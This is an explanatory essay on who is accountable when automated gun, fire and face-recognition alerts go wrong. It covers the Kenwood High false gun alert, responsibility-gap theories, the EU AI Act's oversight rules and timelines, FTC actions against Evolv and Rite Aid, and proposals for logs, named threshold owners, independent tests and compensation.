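The main weakness of the two conditions is that both are matters of degree, and the philosophers don't say what level is enough. People may also disagree about which reasons a system should track. A fire manager may prefer to let a remote fire burn, while a homeowner downwind may want every fire put out at once. If a drone puts out each fire within ten minutes, the homeowner's preference prevails before either of them has heard about the fire. The agency could instead make this choice openly before each fire season by marking on a map where drones may drop water on their own and where they may only observe.

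## Who is accountable when an alert or an automatic response goes wrong?

Several people usually share responsibility for a wrong alert, and each can often show that their own part of the system worked. After police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School over a packet of crisps, the superintendent said the gun detector "did what it was supposed to do", and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had (Parker and Pryce, 2025, *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*). Omnilert, the detector's maker, said the detector had "functioned as intended" (Branch, 2025, *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*). A county councilman called the stop "a complete failure of the AI system".

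The law does little to settle who is accountable. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but the European Commission's draft guidance suggests that they won't cover most smoke, gun and gunshot detectors that only raise an alert. In the United States, people mostly have to rely on advertising law and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

### What each party could have known and changed

Blaming someone is fair only if they could have known about a danger and done something about it. The table applies this test to the Kenwood stop.

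| Party | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which harmless objects and hand positions trigger the detector | The software and the way it shows a cancellation |
| Buyer (the school district) | That false alerts would occur, and who would receive them | The list of recipients, the training and the written procedure |
| Whoever set the threshold | How many more alerts a lower setting brings | The number of alerts |
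| Reviewers | That this alert was false | Whether to cancel it, which they did |
| Principal | That the district's safety staff check every alert | Whom to ring first |
| Police precinct | That a police liaison had helped cancel the alert | Whether to ask before sending a car |
| Patrol officers | What the precinct told them and what they could see | How they approached the students |

The developer knew the most about the detector's mistakes but had no part in the decision to send police. The patrol officers, who had the most power over the student, knew the least about the alert. Public accounts don't seem to show who chose the threshold, or even whether that person worked for the company or the district.

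### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of a learning machine chooses a training method and examples instead of writing the machine's rules, and so can't fully predict what it will do. Control is weakest when a machine keeps learning in use, because it learns partly by making mistakes. Matthias concludes that blaming the maker or the operator for an unforeseeable mistake would be unjust, so nobody is responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

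In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had relied on one person to monitor a system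 that rarely required her to intervene, which people are bad at doing.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) replies to Matthias that the technology itself does not make a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide who will answer for a machine while they develop and adopt it, and a gap often arises because they did not assign that responsibility then.

Matthias's argument explains little about Kenwood. The district had reviewers because everyone knew that the detector would sometimes flag harmless objects, even though nobody could have predicted that this student's hand would trigger an alert. People can be responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm without being able to predict the particular case, as a builder who leaves out a handrail is responsible when someone falls.

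Elish's idea fits the principal fairly well. The police statement pointed to her call, but other people had decided how alerts and cancellations would reach her. She isn't blameless, though, because she could have rung the district's safety staff first.

Johnson's reply fits best. Nobody had the job of making sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert, and no rule required the police to call the safety office before sending a car. The district and the police could have assigned both duties without knowing anything about neural networks.

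Matthias's argument is stronger when a supplier retrains a detector and the new version misses a kind of fire that the old one caught, because the fire agency may have had no way to foresee that particular failure. Even then, someone decided to install the update without first testing it on the old pictures.

Assigning duties can also create the problem Elish describes, if an agency names a responsible officer who can't change the threshold and then takes the blame for other people's decisions.

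### What the EU requires of human oversight

The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Its oversight rules apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state". Stopping a fire detector safely should include telling someone that the building no longer has a working detector.

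The article names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, because overseers who are aware of the bias may still be unable to resist it. In the experiments on monitoring, even experts and people with practice became complacent. A provider could give much better evidence that overseers can resist the bias by reporting how many planted mistakes they caught.

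Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers see a serious risk, they must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and, in many cases, tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

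These duties fall on the organisation, which gives the individual reviewer some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. If those instructions tell reviewers to examine each picture carefully but the deployer gives them only ten seconds, an investigator should find out who set that limit before looking for the reviewer who missed the mistake.

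### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to work for different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system.

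EU or national law can exempt police, border control, migration and asylum from the rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in those areas. Police are among the main users of live face recognition, so this large exception could remove the second check where a mistake is most likely to lead to someone being detained. The check also protects people only if the result reaches whoever acts on the alert, and in the Kenwood case the police set out after three people had rejected the alert.

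The EU separately bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, and that other uses count as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply in London, but if it did, the practice there of stopping people to check that they are obeying court orders would probably not qualify for an exception.

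### Is a wildfire camera high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services or deciding which emergencies come first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets the list. The table gives the examples closest to systems that watch for emergencies.

| System | High-risk? | The draft's reason |
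|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts emergency calls by urgency | Yes | It evaluates calls and sets priorities |
| Wildfire software that triggers or clearly recommends a response | Yes | It helps decide when or where to send crews |
| Software that gives early signs of a disaster, with no link to dispatch | No | It only forecasts |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
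| Cameras that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Yes | They directly protect the site |
| A patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect problems | No | It can't prevent or correct anything |

A system that alerts people to an emergency falls under the dispatch rule only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send help. A camera that marks smoke on a screen and leaves the response to a dispatcher would therefore probably fall outside the rule, as would a street camera that reports a fire to a control room. If the provider added a feature that recommended how many engines to send, the system would become high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a dispatcher had to approve the recommendation, because the Commission says human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

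The distinction is hard to apply to real alerts. An agency that receives an alert with a map position already knows where the fire is, and a Cal Fire official has said that staff begin sending resources when a detection arrives. An agency that connects an ordinary detector to its dispatch software may itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, explains that anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties.

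Gun detectors also seem to fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* lists weapon detectors, gunshot sensors and software that spots unusual movements as outside the law enforcement category, as long as they don't identify anyone. They could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if they sent police automatically. But a system like Baltimore County's, in which staff decide whether to call the police, probably wouldn't be high-risk.

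This is strange because a false gun alert can do more harm to a person than many of the systems on the list. The same camera software could be classed as high-risk at the fence of a power station but exempt from these rules at a school gate. Data protection law would still apply in both places, but it wouldn't require the provider to design the system for effective oversight. A better test for gun detectors would be how police are likely to respond to an alert.

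The European Commission hasn't consistently distinguished high-risk systems from exempt ones for power grids either. Its *Critical Infrastructure* classes one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions. It exempts another that detects them for an operator to check, because it merely enriches the decision, but an engineer could easily describe the same product either way.

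### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law to 8 July. The duties for listed uses, including emergency dispatch and face recognition, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI safety components in products such as medical devices and radio equipment begin on 2 August 2028.

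Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were due to produce for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules.

A system already in service before the new dates has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption gives operators a reason to install a system before December 2027 and then avoid major changes, even when a newer version would make fewer mistakes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Omnibus also delays the dates for public authorities, which include most police forces and fire services.

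The classification guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy, expects to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that even the final text won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans further guidelines on what providers and deployers must do.

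Compensation comes under a different law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective detector put on the market from that date can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, including for medically recognised psychological harm. They still have to show that the detector was defective, and the maker of a gun detector could argue that an occasional false alert isn't a defect if it told customers to check every picture.

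### What the FTC alleged about Evolv

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, whose walk-through weapon scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

According to the complaint, the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. It is unclear from the FTC's summary whether that means half of all people or half of all alerts. If it means half of all people, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 of them each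 morning. At 30 seconds each, the searches would take more than four hours of staff time.

A seller can make a scanner look better by quoting its detection rate at a sensitive setting and its false-alarm rate at a less sensitive one. Both rates would be accurate, but the scanner could not achieve both at once. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates at the same setting.

The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped the testing centre design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

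Evolv settled, and the order bans it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed, labour costs or test results. The order also lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Ferguson stresses that it covers only future conduct and doesn't require Evolv to return any money. It also provides nothing for students who were hurt or needlessly searched by staff, since they weren't Evolv's customers.

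Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided how well the scanners work. An Evolv spokesperson told The Baltimore Sun that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the scanners failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. The case doesn't seem to have hurt sales much, as the company claimed more than 1,300 schools as partners by October 2025.

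Parker and Pryce report that in a pilot in New York's subway stations, an Evolv scanner produced 118 false alarms and detected 12 knives and no guns in about 3,000 searches. The city could report a false-alarm rate of about 4%, but only 9% of the scanner's 130 alerts were for a weapon. The counts don't show how many weapons it missed.

### Buyers, lawsuits and local rules

The FTC has also acted against a buyer. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. Rite Aid's system had sent thousands of false matches to staff, who followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality images, and had failed to track false alerts or train its staff properly. The system once produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in five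 days, across more than 130 shops.

Lawsuits can lead to better rules as well as money, but they take years. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or solely on a witness picking the person from a line-up that relied on one. The settlement requires an audit of cases going back to 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

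Someone in Taki Allen's position would have a harder case. American law often protects police officers who reasonably act on information that turns out to be wrong. The principal reported what she believed was a danger, and Omnilert had only asked people to look at a picture. Each of them could offer a plausible defence, even though together they put a teenager in serious danger. A claim against the district over how it arranged the alerts would fit the facts better, but public bodies have legal protections too.

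Some state and local rules require checks before harm occurs. Washington state's face recognition law requires agencies to test a system in working conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Trained people with the authority to change those decisions must review them, and vendors must make independent testing possible. Maryland doesn't let police establish probable cause from a face recognition match alone. But neither law would have applied to the Kenwood alert, because the software wasn't using face recognition.

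A 2020 law requires New York City's police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use, including gunshot sensors, and an inspector general audits whether they comply. In Baltimore, by contrast, the school board approved Evolv scanners for 26 high schools without public input, in a single vote on nine funding items. After the Kenwood stop, a city councilman proposed oversight hearings, but his office said the council has little control over the school system's contracts.

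### Logs of alerts and cancellations

Investigators used time records to reconstruct the Kenwood stop almost minute by minute, but without attendance logs they couldn't check who had been trained. A useful alert log records the detector's score, the threshold, the software version and the picture as the reviewer saw it. It also shows who approved or cancelled the alert, how long they took, and whether each recipient opened the cancellation. The AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to show who verified each match, which would be sensible for gun alerts too.

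The Act's six-month minimum for keeping records may be too short. London police stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match in February 2024, and his court case over the force's policy lasted until April 2026. Keeping everything for years is also a problem, because pictures from false alerts mostly show innocent people. An operator could delete routine pictures after six months but keep the records of any alert that led to a stop until the deadline for a claim has passed.

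### Published counts and named owners

When an operator publishes its alert counts, outsiders can check its claims. They can see the racial imbalance in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts from its published figures, but they cannot make a similar check on California's wildfire cameras.

Operators should publish false alarms and missed events together, with a miss rate based partly on staged tests. They should also report unresolved alerts separately, because the claimed accuracy of gunshot sensors depends heavily on how those alerts are counted.

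Each threshold should also have a named owner. Before changing it, that person could write down how many more alerts they expect each day, how many staff are available to check them, and how many real events the new setting would miss. If the owner approves a tenfold rise in false alarms without hiring anyone, others can later examine that decision. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming an owner reduces mistakes, but it takes almost no effort and would have answered one of the open questions about Kenwood.

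### Tests that the seller can't edit

The best evidence for independent evaluation comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. After researchers published the error rates of three companies' products, Raji and Buolamwini tested them again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from two companies that the first audit had not named misclassified 23% and 31% of these women. The named companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison suggests that publicity helped.

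The Evolv case shows that an independent tester should publish its plan before the test begins, and that the company should have no power to edit the report, though it can reply in an appendix. The tester should also be able to stage events, because otherwise it has to rely on the operators' own counts, as the French evaluation committee did.

### Redress for people wrongly stopped

As the French railway fine showed, people may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and then they can't complain about it. Police and security staff who stop someone because of an alert should tell the person so in writing, and explain how to complain and have the record corrected. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but if gun detectors fall outside that category, the people they flag won't have this right.

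Operators could also pay a fixed sum to anyone whom police wrongly stop after a false alert, without making them prove who was at fault. Suppose a school district paid $10,000 per person. A manager who expected a lower alert threshold to cause three more wrongful stops a year would have to budget another $30,000. The district would bear part of a loss that now falls almost entirely on the student, and it could require the vendor to share the expense. A fixed payment could make such stops seem like an ordinary expense, so it shouldn't replace an investigation or prevent someone with a serious injury from suing for more.
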